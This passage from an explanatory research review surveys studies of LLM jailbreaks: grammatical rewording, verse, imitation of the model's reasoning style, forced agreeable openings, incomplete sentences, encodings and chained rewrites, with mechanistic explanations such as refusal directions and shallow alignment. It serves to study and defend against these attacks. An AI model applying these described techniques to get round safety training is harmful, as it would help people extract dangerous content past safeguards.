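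*s* = cos(*h*, μ(harmful)) − cos(*h*, μ(harmless)),

where cos measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score, averaged over the layers, means that the activations look more like those for the harmful set.

The researchers built this classifier from commands alone, but it was about 70% accurate on both new commands and the other seven forms. Guessing would be right half the time, so the signal is modest, probably because the harmless prompts were designed to resemble the harmful ones. But the signal did not weaken when the grammar changed, even though the success rates varied enormously. A failure to detect harm therefore probably doesn't explain the grammatical effect, though it may explain other jailbreaks. According to *HARC* (2026), a DAN prompt left the harm signal intact while the model processed the prompt, but a jailbreak that disguised the request as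 code suppressed the signal, so the activations resembled those for harmless prompts.

Klerings and colleagues next looked for the part of the model that made grammar affect refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, they searched for features that differed between commands and conditionals and also strengthened the refusal direction, the pattern of activation that largely governs whether a model refuses. One of these features was automatically labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

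The researchers then steered the model by adjusting the strength of this feature while the model ran. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B complied with 97 of the 700 harmful prompts that were not commands. With the feature amplified, it refused all 97. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount produced refusals only 18% of the time, so the result was not a side effect of disturbing the model. Steering similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B turned 97% and 98% of compliant replies into refusals.

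The effect was weaker in the other direction. Turning the feature down on harmful commands removed the refusal in 23% of cases, but the reply was often harmless, and only 8% of the commands got a harmful answer. Amplifying the feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless lookalike prompts it had previously answered.

### Refusal as a conjunction

From these results, Klerings and colleagues infer that training has taught the models to refuse requests that are both harmful and phrased as commands. They call this a "soft AND-gate". Harm is needed, since three of the models refused at most 1% of harmless everyday commands.

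The other half of the conjunction is less secure. The paper's conclusion calls syntax a necessary condition for refusal, but its own results contradict this. In the single-reply test, Gemma 2 2B still refused 76 of the 100 conditional requests and 98 of the 100 statements. A weighted sum fits these numbers better than a conjunction. Harm and form both push towards refusal, and the model refuses when the total passes some threshold, roughly

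*a* × harm + *b* × form > threshold.

On this picture a very harmful request passes the threshold in any grammatical form, and form decides the closer cases.

The high refusal rate for statements also suggests that models respond to more than whether a prompt is a command. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements may both make the harmful purpose more explicit than the other forms do. If so, some of the apparent sensitivity to grammar is sensitivity to how openly the prompt expresses its purpose.

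### Training data and retraining

The most likely source of such a cue is the data that developers use after pretraining. Klerings and colleagues examined the public datasets behind three model families and classified the last sentence of each prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81–87% of the Olmo 3 data, depending on the stage of training, 59–81% of the Apertus data and 60–82% of the Tulu 3 data. The safety examples in the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data were more evenly split between commands and questions, yet both families still showed the gap, so a shortage of questions among the safety examples can't fully explain it.

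To test the cause directly, the researchers trained three copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not yet trained to chat. The first copy's training data had no safety examples. Safety examples made up about 1% of the data for the other two, phrased as commands for one copy and in a mixture of forms for the other. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each copy answered at least once in ten tries.

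| Form of the request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

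Training on safety examples phrased as commands eliminated harmful answers to commands, but the rate of harmful answers to the conditional form fell only from 90% to 85%. Training on mixed examples cut that rate to 8%, with little effect on four tests of general ability. This is good evidence that the grammar of the training examples controls how far refusal generalizes.

The success rate fell from 85% to 8% for the conditional form but rose from 0% to 23% for plain commands. The worst-case success rate therefore fell from 85% to 23%, not to 8% as the paper's introduction says. Klerings and colleagues suspect that the rest of the data, still mostly commands, taught the model to obey commands, while fewer of the safety examples taught it to refuse them.

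The copy trained without safety examples had no refusals to generalise from, but it still answered 90% of the conditional requests and only 38% of the commands. Some of the gap must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps pretraining or differences in how easily each form draws out a full answer. The researchers present the retraining as a test of the cause, not as a complete remedy.

This evidence comes from 100 English requests and open models of at most 70 billion parameters, tested without the filters used in commercial products. The steering experiments used even smaller models. The results show that grammar alone can affect refusal, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much it affects today's largest commercial models.

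### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (late 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues covered more commercial models, testing 25 models from nine companies. They first wrote 20 harmful requests as poems by hand, in English and Italian. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from none of the 20 on GPT-5 nano to all 20 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

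Twenty carefully written poems say little about verse in general, so they also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. They sent each prompt once in prose and once in verse. The average success rate rose from 8.1% to 43.1%, but the companies' models differed greatly:

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
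| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The paper's title overstates the result by calling verse a universal jailbreak. Verse failed on most requests overall, and on more than nine in ten requests to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose. Switching from prose to verse raised the rate of unsafe replies by 62 percentage points for one company's models and by three for another's, so a structure's effect depends heavily on the model.

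A low attack success rate may not always reflect good safety training. Among the GPT-5 models, the smallest gave the fewest unsafe replies to verse (1.5%) and the largest gave the most (6.1%). The pattern was less consistent among the Claude models. Bisconti and colleagues hypothesize that small models may fail to work out the request in a poem.

The exact figures are also open to doubt. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and all three were among the 25 being tested. Their judgments agreed strongly with human labels on 600 replies. But the researchers counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so an attack could count as a success without producing usable instructions.

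These problems can't easily explain a rise as large as 35 points, but its exact cause is less clear. Poetry changes vocabulary, imagery, rhythm and often framing all at once, and Bisconti and colleagues accept that putting a request into verse slightly shifts its meaning. They did not test these changes separately, so the study shows that a poetic rewrite can defeat refusal, but not that rhyme or metre contributes.

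### Style as a sign of who is speaking

Style can also mislead a model about where a passage came from. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking more from style than from the role tags meant to identify the speaker.

To measure this, the researchers put identical stretches of ordinary web text inside the tags for each of the five roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations which tags surrounded the text. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a real conversation about gardening. With the original tags in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the reasoning was enough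 to produce the internal state that the tags normally produce, even when the tags were wrong.

The pattern in that one conversation also appeared across 200 conversations on four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Text that users wrote but that was tagged as tool output still registered as user text with a probability of 76–88%, and as tool output with a probability of at most 20%.

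Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion affects refusal. Prompts containing a passage that sounded like the model's own reasoning and argued for answering a harmful request succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove that style, the success rate fell to 10%.

Even if rewording also weakened the argument, that change in content is unlikely to explain the effect, because passages with absurd arguments succeeded about as often as passages with plausible ones (60% against 63%). Across 626 attempts, the success rate also rose with the degree of confusion the classifier measured, from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

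Position has a similar effect. The further a passage was from the start of a long system prompt, the less the models' activations represented it as coming from the system, and inserting extra system tags did not help. Ye and colleagues think this is why instructions in long system prompts lose priority.

This explanation covers only prompts that imitate another speaker. A past-tense question still reads as coming from the user, so its success needs a different explanation.

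### Whether content matters more

These results are compatible with the view that content matters more than form. On this view, models refuse mainly because a request is harmful, the kind of harm largely determines how firmly they refuse, and wording changes the outcome only in borderline cases. Yu and colleagues' findings fit this view, since the topic of a request predicted success better than the broad category of jailbreak prompt did. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pre-registered test in which a small model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. In the steering experiments, turning down the "imperative" feature left most refusals of harmful commands in place.

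For their benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside established jailbreaks. Overall, unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a difference of 7.6 points that they call the resilience gap. In this sample, the content of a request mattered more than the average jailbreak. Plain requests drew unsafe replies 1.6% of the time for violent crimes and 20.3% of the time for sexual content, a difference of nearly 19 points.

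But the jailbreaks also made content matter less. Under attack, the rates for the 11 hazards ranged from 14.8% to 22.7%. The rate for sexual content fell slightly. The rates rose most for violent crimes (15.1 points) and indiscriminate weapons (14.2 points), where the models had refused plain requests most reliably. Reliable refusal of plain requests about a topic therefore did not guarantee that the models would refuse requests in another form as reliably.

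In the poetry study, form affected the rate of unsafe replies much more than content did. The rate for prose requests ranged from 5.1% to 12.4% across 12 hazards, a difference of about seven points, while verse raised it by at least 24.6 points for every hazard. The two studies used different models, ways of wrapping requests and judges, so neither shows whether form matters more than content in general. An average over many jailbreaks also includes some that no longer work, which makes form look less important than a test of one effective technique would.

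Three of the larger models tested by Maple and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to attack prompts than to plain requests. This could reflect real robustness, a failure to understand the altered prompts, or errors by the automated judge, whose error rate was above the project's target. The models may also have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. In that case form still mattered, but it made refusal more likely, as it did when GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one inside a familiar jailbreak prompt.

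The controlled experiments show that changing the grammar or style of a fixed request can turn a refusal into an answer, so content alone doesn't determine the response. They don't show that form matters more than content in general, and how much each matters will depend on which requests and forms a study includes. A statistical analysis in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that the model, the attack strategy and the kind of harm all helped to predict success. Success still varied widely between individual prompts after the analysis accounted for these factors.

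The effect of changing a request's form also depends on its content. Past-tense questions worked nearly every time on most models for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which remain when the tense changes and are often enough to trigger a refusal. The rewording also worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge, which a model can give just as well when asked about the past.

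## Why safety training leaves gaps that structure can reach

The experiments on grammar and speaker style show that refusal depends on features of a prompt that have little to do with harm, but they don't fully explain why. Researchers have looked for explanations in the training goals and data, the part of a reply that training changes, and the activations that precede a refusal.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

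*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, one of which it calls competing objectives. Pretraining rewards likely continuations of a text, later training rewards following instructions, and safety training rewards refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt can make a refusal score badly on the first two objectives.

The other failure, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Suppose the bakery used only English examples to teach its assistant to protect the ginger biscuit recipe. The assistant might understand a Welsh request for the recipe and still not refuse it.

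To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. One method, aimed at competing objectives, told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would be unlikely. This worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase. Another method gave the model rules against the wording typical of refusals. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

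These comparisons are more informative than the success rates alone because each control kept the same layout and changed only the part that was supposed to matter. But the samples are small, with 22% representing seven requests and 6% representing two. The agreeable phrase also never worked on Claude v1.3.

To test mismatched generalization, the researchers put the request into a standard computer encoding and asked for the reply in the same encoding. The attack succeeded on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude v1.3. It succeeded on only 3% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that mostly couldn't follow the encoding and so gave unclear replies 91% of the time.

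The two failures also overlap. Encoding both the request and the reply worked on 34% of attempts against GPT-4, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the reply. Wei and colleagues infer that the start of the reply helps determine whether the model refuses, which is also why the agreeable phrase works.

Their account predicts that making a model larger will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. It also predicts that mismatched generalization may get worse as models grow, unless developers extend safety training as fast as abilities expand, and that training against one kind of prompt should leave others open. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play prompt in the study, including one with a harmless request. Yet at least one other method worked against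 Claude v1.3 for each of the 32 harmful requests.

Evidence on model size is mixed, and greater ability makes models more vulnerable to some jailbreaks but not all. In *HARC*, a jailbreak that disguises requests as code succeeded 35.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 68.8% on Llama 3.1 70B, as Wei and colleagues would predict. But in Wei and colleagues' own tests, a popular role-play prompt worked less often on GPT-4 (75%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%).

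The account's main weakness is that both failures are broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Wei and colleagues also had only indirect evidence, because they couldn't inspect the companies' training data or model weights. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failures a hypothesis and said the reasons for them were "insufficiently understood".

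Klerings and colleagues have since tested mismatched generalization more directly in a retraining experiment, and found that refusals learned from commands barely carried over to conditionals. The competing objectives hypothesis needs a similar experiment, in which researchers vary how strongly training rewards obedience and measure which jailbreaks become easier.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

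In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests.

To measure the depth of the change, the researchers compared chat models with the base models from which their developers had made them. They took a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. For each position *k* in the answer, they gave both models the request and the answer's first *k* − 1 tokens, then compared the models' predictions for the next token:

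*D*(*k*) = Σ π_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) · log [π_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) / π_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁)].

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and π is the probability a model assigns to it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

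The arithmetic of prediction makes this outcome unsurprising. If *h* is a harmful answer and *h*₁ its first token, then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor, and little in the training process reduces the rest. People who write model replies for training don't normally start answering a harmful request and then refuse it. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer for the scoring to penalise.

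Even without safety training, a model can behave more safely if its answer starts with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama 2 base model to start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

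Conversely, when the researchers started the Llama 2 chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. Someone using an ordinary chat box can't write the start of the model's reply, but they can exploit the same weakness with a prompt that asks for an agreeable opening.

Qi and colleagues proposed training models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples in which the reply could begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before breaking off and refusing. They then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on these examples, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this training. An optimised suffix is a string of characters that software finds by trial and error and adds to the end of a request.

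| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer forced | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens forced | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the repair worked best against forced openings, which closely resembled its training examples, and only halved the suffixes' success rate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the repair as less effective against attacks that the training did not cover.

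Safety-relevant changes need not be concentrated in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess each request before answering it. Its divergence from the version without this training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Training had moved the change, although it still came early.

Kwon found that forcing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to begin its replies agreeably cut its refusal rate from 100% to 3%. A classifier that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt still gave the requests the model answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests.

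Part of this result was inevitable because the forced opening cannot alter activations from the prompt, which the model processes first. But the experiment also shows that a strong harm signal is not enough to prevent a harmful answer. When Kwon used a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused.

Kwon then strengthened the harm signal at different points in the reply to see where it could bring refusal back. Strengthening it over the first half raised the refusal rate to 42%. The rate reached only 6% for the second half, even at double strength, and 9% for the first generated token alone. Restoring refusal therefore depends mostly on the early part of the reply, but on more than its first token.

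The forced opening seems to work mostly through ordinary text prediction. When Kwon cut the connections from the early part of the reply to the opening, a base model's rate of harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Cutting equally strong connections to other parts of the prompt left the rate at 64%. A base model has no safety training to defeat, so the effect must come from its tendency to continue text. This supports Wei and colleagues' view that pretraining favours finishing an answer once it has begun. The models were mostly small, although the result also held for a base model with 7 billion parameters.

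An unfinished sentence in the user's message creates a similar pull. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) added nine kinds of lead-in to harmful questions, each of which left the sentence incomplete. Open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families gave harmful replies more often to the incomplete prompts than to the complete questions. When the models refused, they tended to finish the sentence first.

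The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model to break off and refuse, using three of the nine kinds of lead-in. The model improved much on only one of the three. Of the six kinds left out of training, it improved on one and changed little or got worse on the others. The same training made Qwen3 4B give harmful replies more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that abrupt refusals clashed with that model's tendency to reinterpret harmful requests in a safe way.

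The scoring counted any harmful content as a successful attack, so the rates may overstate how useful the replies were. This matters less when comparing the rates before and after training. The Llama model seems to have learned to refuse after particular phrases but not to stop harmful continuations in general, which is another example of mismatched generalization.

Shallow alignment explains why a model tends to keep complying once it has started, but not why a question in the past tense gets a compliant first token when a command does not. That difference must come from how the model processes the prompt.

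### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each token, a model keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds. The researchers ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded this vector after each instruction had ended but before the reply began. At a given layer and position, the difference of means is

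*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *x*(*t*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ *x*(*t*),

where *x*(*t*) is the vector for instruction *t*. The first sum runs over the harmful set *H* and the second over the harmless set *B*. Each layer and position gives a candidate *r*, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that affected refusal most while disturbing other behaviour least. This is the refusal direction.

Adding the direction *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had previously refused. These results show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

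The researchers also tested whether a jailbreak acts on this direction. They added one optimised suffix, which worked on Qwen 1.8B, to 128 harmful requests. This suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the optimised suffix, the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Xie and colleagues likewise found that activations lined up less closely with the refusal direction when a model processed adversarial prompts.

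Structure can therefore affect whether the model refuses, because text that adds nothing to the request can still weaken the internal signal that leads to refusal. But the suffix analysis covers only one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. They found it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, so it might represent harm or danger instead of an intention to refuse.

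Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts called for refusal on safety grounds, while others lacked necessary information or required something the model couldn't do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

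Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful requests and false refusals rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal. Joad and colleagues conclude that a varied internal structure can behave like a single control knob when researchers steer the model. Successfully steering a model with one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses only one.

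### Different structures, different internal effects

A model might answer a harmful request because it fails to register the harm, or because it registers the harm but doesn't refuse. *Minionese* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that registering harm and refusing can occur separately. Activations at the end of the user's request contain a harm signal, and those just before the reply contain a separate refusal signal.

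*HARC* measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak: DAN persona prompts, rewrites produced by an attacking language model, and requests disguised as code. It measured the harm signal again while the model was replying. The table summarises the pattern for successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
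|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Automated rewrite | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| Code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona prompts broke the link between harm and refusal, while the other two kinds made the request register as less harmful. *HARC* suggests that the rewrites looked like educational questions, which would explain why they scored lower on harm than even harmless prompts. A rewrite might also remove some of the harm from a request, which would make a lower score partly correct. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the harm signal returned once the model began to answer.

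By then it was apparently too late to change the reply, which fits Kwon's finding that the outcome depends on an early stretch.

*HARC*'s results for rewrites are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the refusal-direction account, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was high. They also don't fit the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

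The three-way division was also less clear on Qwen 2.5 7B, where persona prompts and rewrites each produced moderate to high levels of both signals and only the code prompts looked harmless. The internal effect of a structure therefore depends partly on the model.

The distinction still helped predict which jailbreaks retraining would weaken. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to link the two signals, the success rate fell from 47% to 6% for the rewrites, but only from 35% to 29% for the code prompts. The training had less effect on code prompts because they produce little harm signal to link to refusal.

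Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, traced the effect of rewriting to individual features in the models' activations. They propose that a fictional setting activates story features, which inhibit features the model needs to refuse. In five open models, rewriting a refused request into a successful jailbreak made the inhibition of the main safety features two to four times stronger and reduced their activity by up to 80%.

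To test whether inhibition could cause compliance by itself, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and strengthened the features that inhibited a safety feature. The models then complied more often with related harmful requests, while strengthening random features had no such effect. Suppressing safety features is therefore a plausible cause of some jailbreaks, which helps explain how a harmless story could weaken refusal.

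Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared a much wider range of structures, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. They trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers did well on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but not reliably on other kinds.

Some of these classifiers were linear and could only add up weighted activations, as a single direction does. Others were non-linear and could also respond to combinations of activations. When the researchers used the classifiers to guide changes to the activations, the non-linear ones shifted compliance more strongly and reliably. A single direction therefore doesn't capture everything that makes jailbreaks succeed.

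Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms. Their interventions are stronger evidence for this than their transfer results, because the interventions changed what the model did. The transfer results alone would not establish it, since a classifier could fail on a new family of jailbreaks because it had learned the typical wording of the old one.

### One account at several levels

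These explanations mostly concern different stages, so several can be true of the same jailbreak. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization describe how training leaves a gap. The harm and refusal signals describe the model's state after it processes the prompt, and shallow alignment describes what happens once the reply begins.

With a persona prompt, for example, training to follow instructions makes the model more likely to play the part. The refusal signal stays low even though the harm signal is high, the model complies in its first few tokens, and ordinary text prediction continues the answer from there. With a code prompt, the failure starts earlier, because the model barely detects that the request is harmful.

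Safety training can evidently fail to generalize either in detecting harm or in connecting harm to refusal. In the grammar experiments, training on narrow safety examples let conditional requests through even though the harm signal had not weakened. Mismatched generalization therefore does not always remove the harm signal, so an intact signal is not enough to show that competing objectives caused a failure.

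One remaining disagreement is whether all jailbreaks eventually act on a single refusal mechanism. Researchers could test this by restoring the refusal signal to its normal strength under each family of attack. If the mechanism is shared, refusal should return every time, without a rise in false refusals.

Kwon's work on forced openings comes close to such a test, and its result favours a more complex explanation. Strengthening the harm direction restored refusal in 42% of cases. Adding the full difference between the model's refusing and complying states over the same stretch restored it in 74%, and a random change of the same size restored it in none. The comparison used a harm direction and one type of attack, so it can't settle the question for the refusal direction or for persona prompts.

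Another disagreement is whether shallow alignment or narrow training data is the more basic problem. If shallow alignment is the root cause, a model that learns to recover at any point in a reply should also resist unfamiliar prompt structures. If narrow training data is, the protection should fade as prompts become less like the training examples. The evidence so far leans towards narrow data, because the repair by Qi and colleagues helped least against optimised suffixes, and the training by Kim and colleagues failed on most kinds of lead-in it had left out.

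These studies used different models and training examples, so they don't isolate either cause. A better experiment would train several copies of one base model, varying the range of prompt structures in the safety data separately from the point in the reply at which refusal begins. Researchers would then test every copy on structures that none of them had seen. Klerings and colleagues did part of this by varying the grammar of the safety examples. For the largest commercial models, only the developers, or outsiders they give access to, can run the full experiment, because it requires the base model and control over its training.

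## Combining components: when a more complex prompt works better and when it works worse

If different structures weaken refusal in different ways, a prompt that combines several might work better than any one alone. Liu and colleagues inferred this in 2023 because prompts that mixed two types succeeded, but they also saw very complex prompts confuse the model.

Both effects are plausible. For a jailbreak to succeed, the model has to work out the request and comply with it, and the exchange has to get past any filters:

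P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies | understands) × P(passes filters | understands and complies).

An extra component can raise one of these factors and lower another. Suppose the bakery's customer asks in Welsh for the ginger biscuit recipe and scrambles the letters. The assistant may no longer recognise that it should refuse, but it may also fail to understand that the customer wants a recipe. Three studies from 2026 tested how often the gain outweighs the loss.

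### Chaining two rewrites

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, took 12 simple ways of transforming a request, such as translating or paraphrasing it, and tried every ordered pair (12 × 11 = 132). A language model carried out each transformation τ, and the output of one became the input of the next:

P″ = τ₂(τ₁(P)).

They did this for 520 harmful requests from a public test set and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. They chose these older models because the models refused plain harmful requests but didn't block every weak jailbreak, which made it possible to see whether combinations helped or hurt.

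A pair had to meet two conditions to count as a success. One, called completeness, is that both transformations persist, so the final prompt still shows recognisable traces of each. The other, called validity, is that the pair beats either transformation alone:

ASR(τ₁ then τ₂) > max[ASR(τ₁), ASR(τ₂)],

where ASR is the attack success rate. Without the completeness condition, a "pair" might really be a single transformation that had overwritten the other. Without the validity condition, one strong transformation could make a useless partner look effective.

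Only 5–14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions, depending on the model. The rest either lost one of the transformations too often or kept both and did no better than the stronger one alone. No pair outperformed its components on all three models.

Transformations often destroyed each other. For example, scrambling a request's characters first usually left no prompts in which both changes survived. For the DeepSeek model, the median pair of transformations survived together in 134 of 520 prompts, or about a quarter. Bugnot and colleagues report that roughly half the pairs were compatible, but this figure means little because they set the cut-off at the median, so about half the pairs had to pass.

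Even when both transformations persisted in the prompt, the pair often failed. In one group of pairs, both persisted in an average of 338 prompts, but the success rate was only 0.76%.

Much of the apparent benefit of combining transformations came from a single strong one. Alone, it succeeded on 46.6% to 69.9% of requests, depending on the model, while the other 11 averaged between 3.4% and 9.8%. A weak transformation followed by the strong one succeeded much more often than the weak one alone, but consistently less often than the strong one alone. Reversing the order lowered the success rate further. The paper's discussion section lists the strong transformation among those that produced synergy, but the paper's results do not support this.

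The figure of 5–14% could be too high, because a pair qualified by beating its components by any margin. If a pair and both its components had the same true success rate, the pair would have the highest measured rate about a third of the time by chance. Bugnot and colleagues also calculated each pair's success rate only from the prompts in which both transformations survived, but each single transformation's rate from all 520. The rates therefore cover different sets of requests, some of which may have been easier than others.

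The figure could also understate what an attacker can do. Each rewrite was applied without regard to the one before, whereas a person could combine two techniques so that both are preserved. Bugnot and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the threat. Their experiment is good evidence that applying one rewrite after another usually fails, but not that careful combinations do.

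### Techniques that fail alone

A smaller study reports a much larger benefit from combining techniques. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined three known techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that they say resists each technique on its own. They prepared 70 harmful prompts, ten in each of seven categories, and reported a success rate of 14.3% for one technique alone and 71.4% for all three together.

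However, one of the pairs also reached 71.4%, so adding the third technique to it brought no improvement. The other two pairs reached 28.6% and 42.9%. Which two techniques the researchers combined therefore mattered more than whether they used two or three.

Each of these percentages is the share of seven categories in which the attack succeeded, so the rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is a rise from one category to five. With so few categories, the difference is not conventionally significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The comparison also includes only one of the three techniques by itself. If either of the others had succeeded in five categories alone, combining them would have added nothing.

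Shida and colleagues suggest that doing several tasks at once uses up the model's capacity for reasoning about safety, but they did not measure that capacity. Their results would also fit mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers each technique but not the combination.

In the Italian student exercise, the most effective pair of techniques that Giarrusso and colleagues recorded succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But one of the two had a success rate of 31.1% across all the combinations in which students used it, so pairing it with the other technique brought no visible gain. Successful conversations were also no wordier, averaging 169 words compared with 177 for the whole collection.

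### A toolkit of 67 components

For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI tested longer combinations on current commercial models with their safeguards in place. In the technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe a toolkit of 67 components:

- 23 core strategies carry the request and can work as jailbreaks by themselves.
- 21 augmentations add something around the request, such as a persona or a claim of authority.
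- 17 transformations change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning text into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

The components came mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers wrote new versions instead of copying the originals, because developers patch widely shared wordings.

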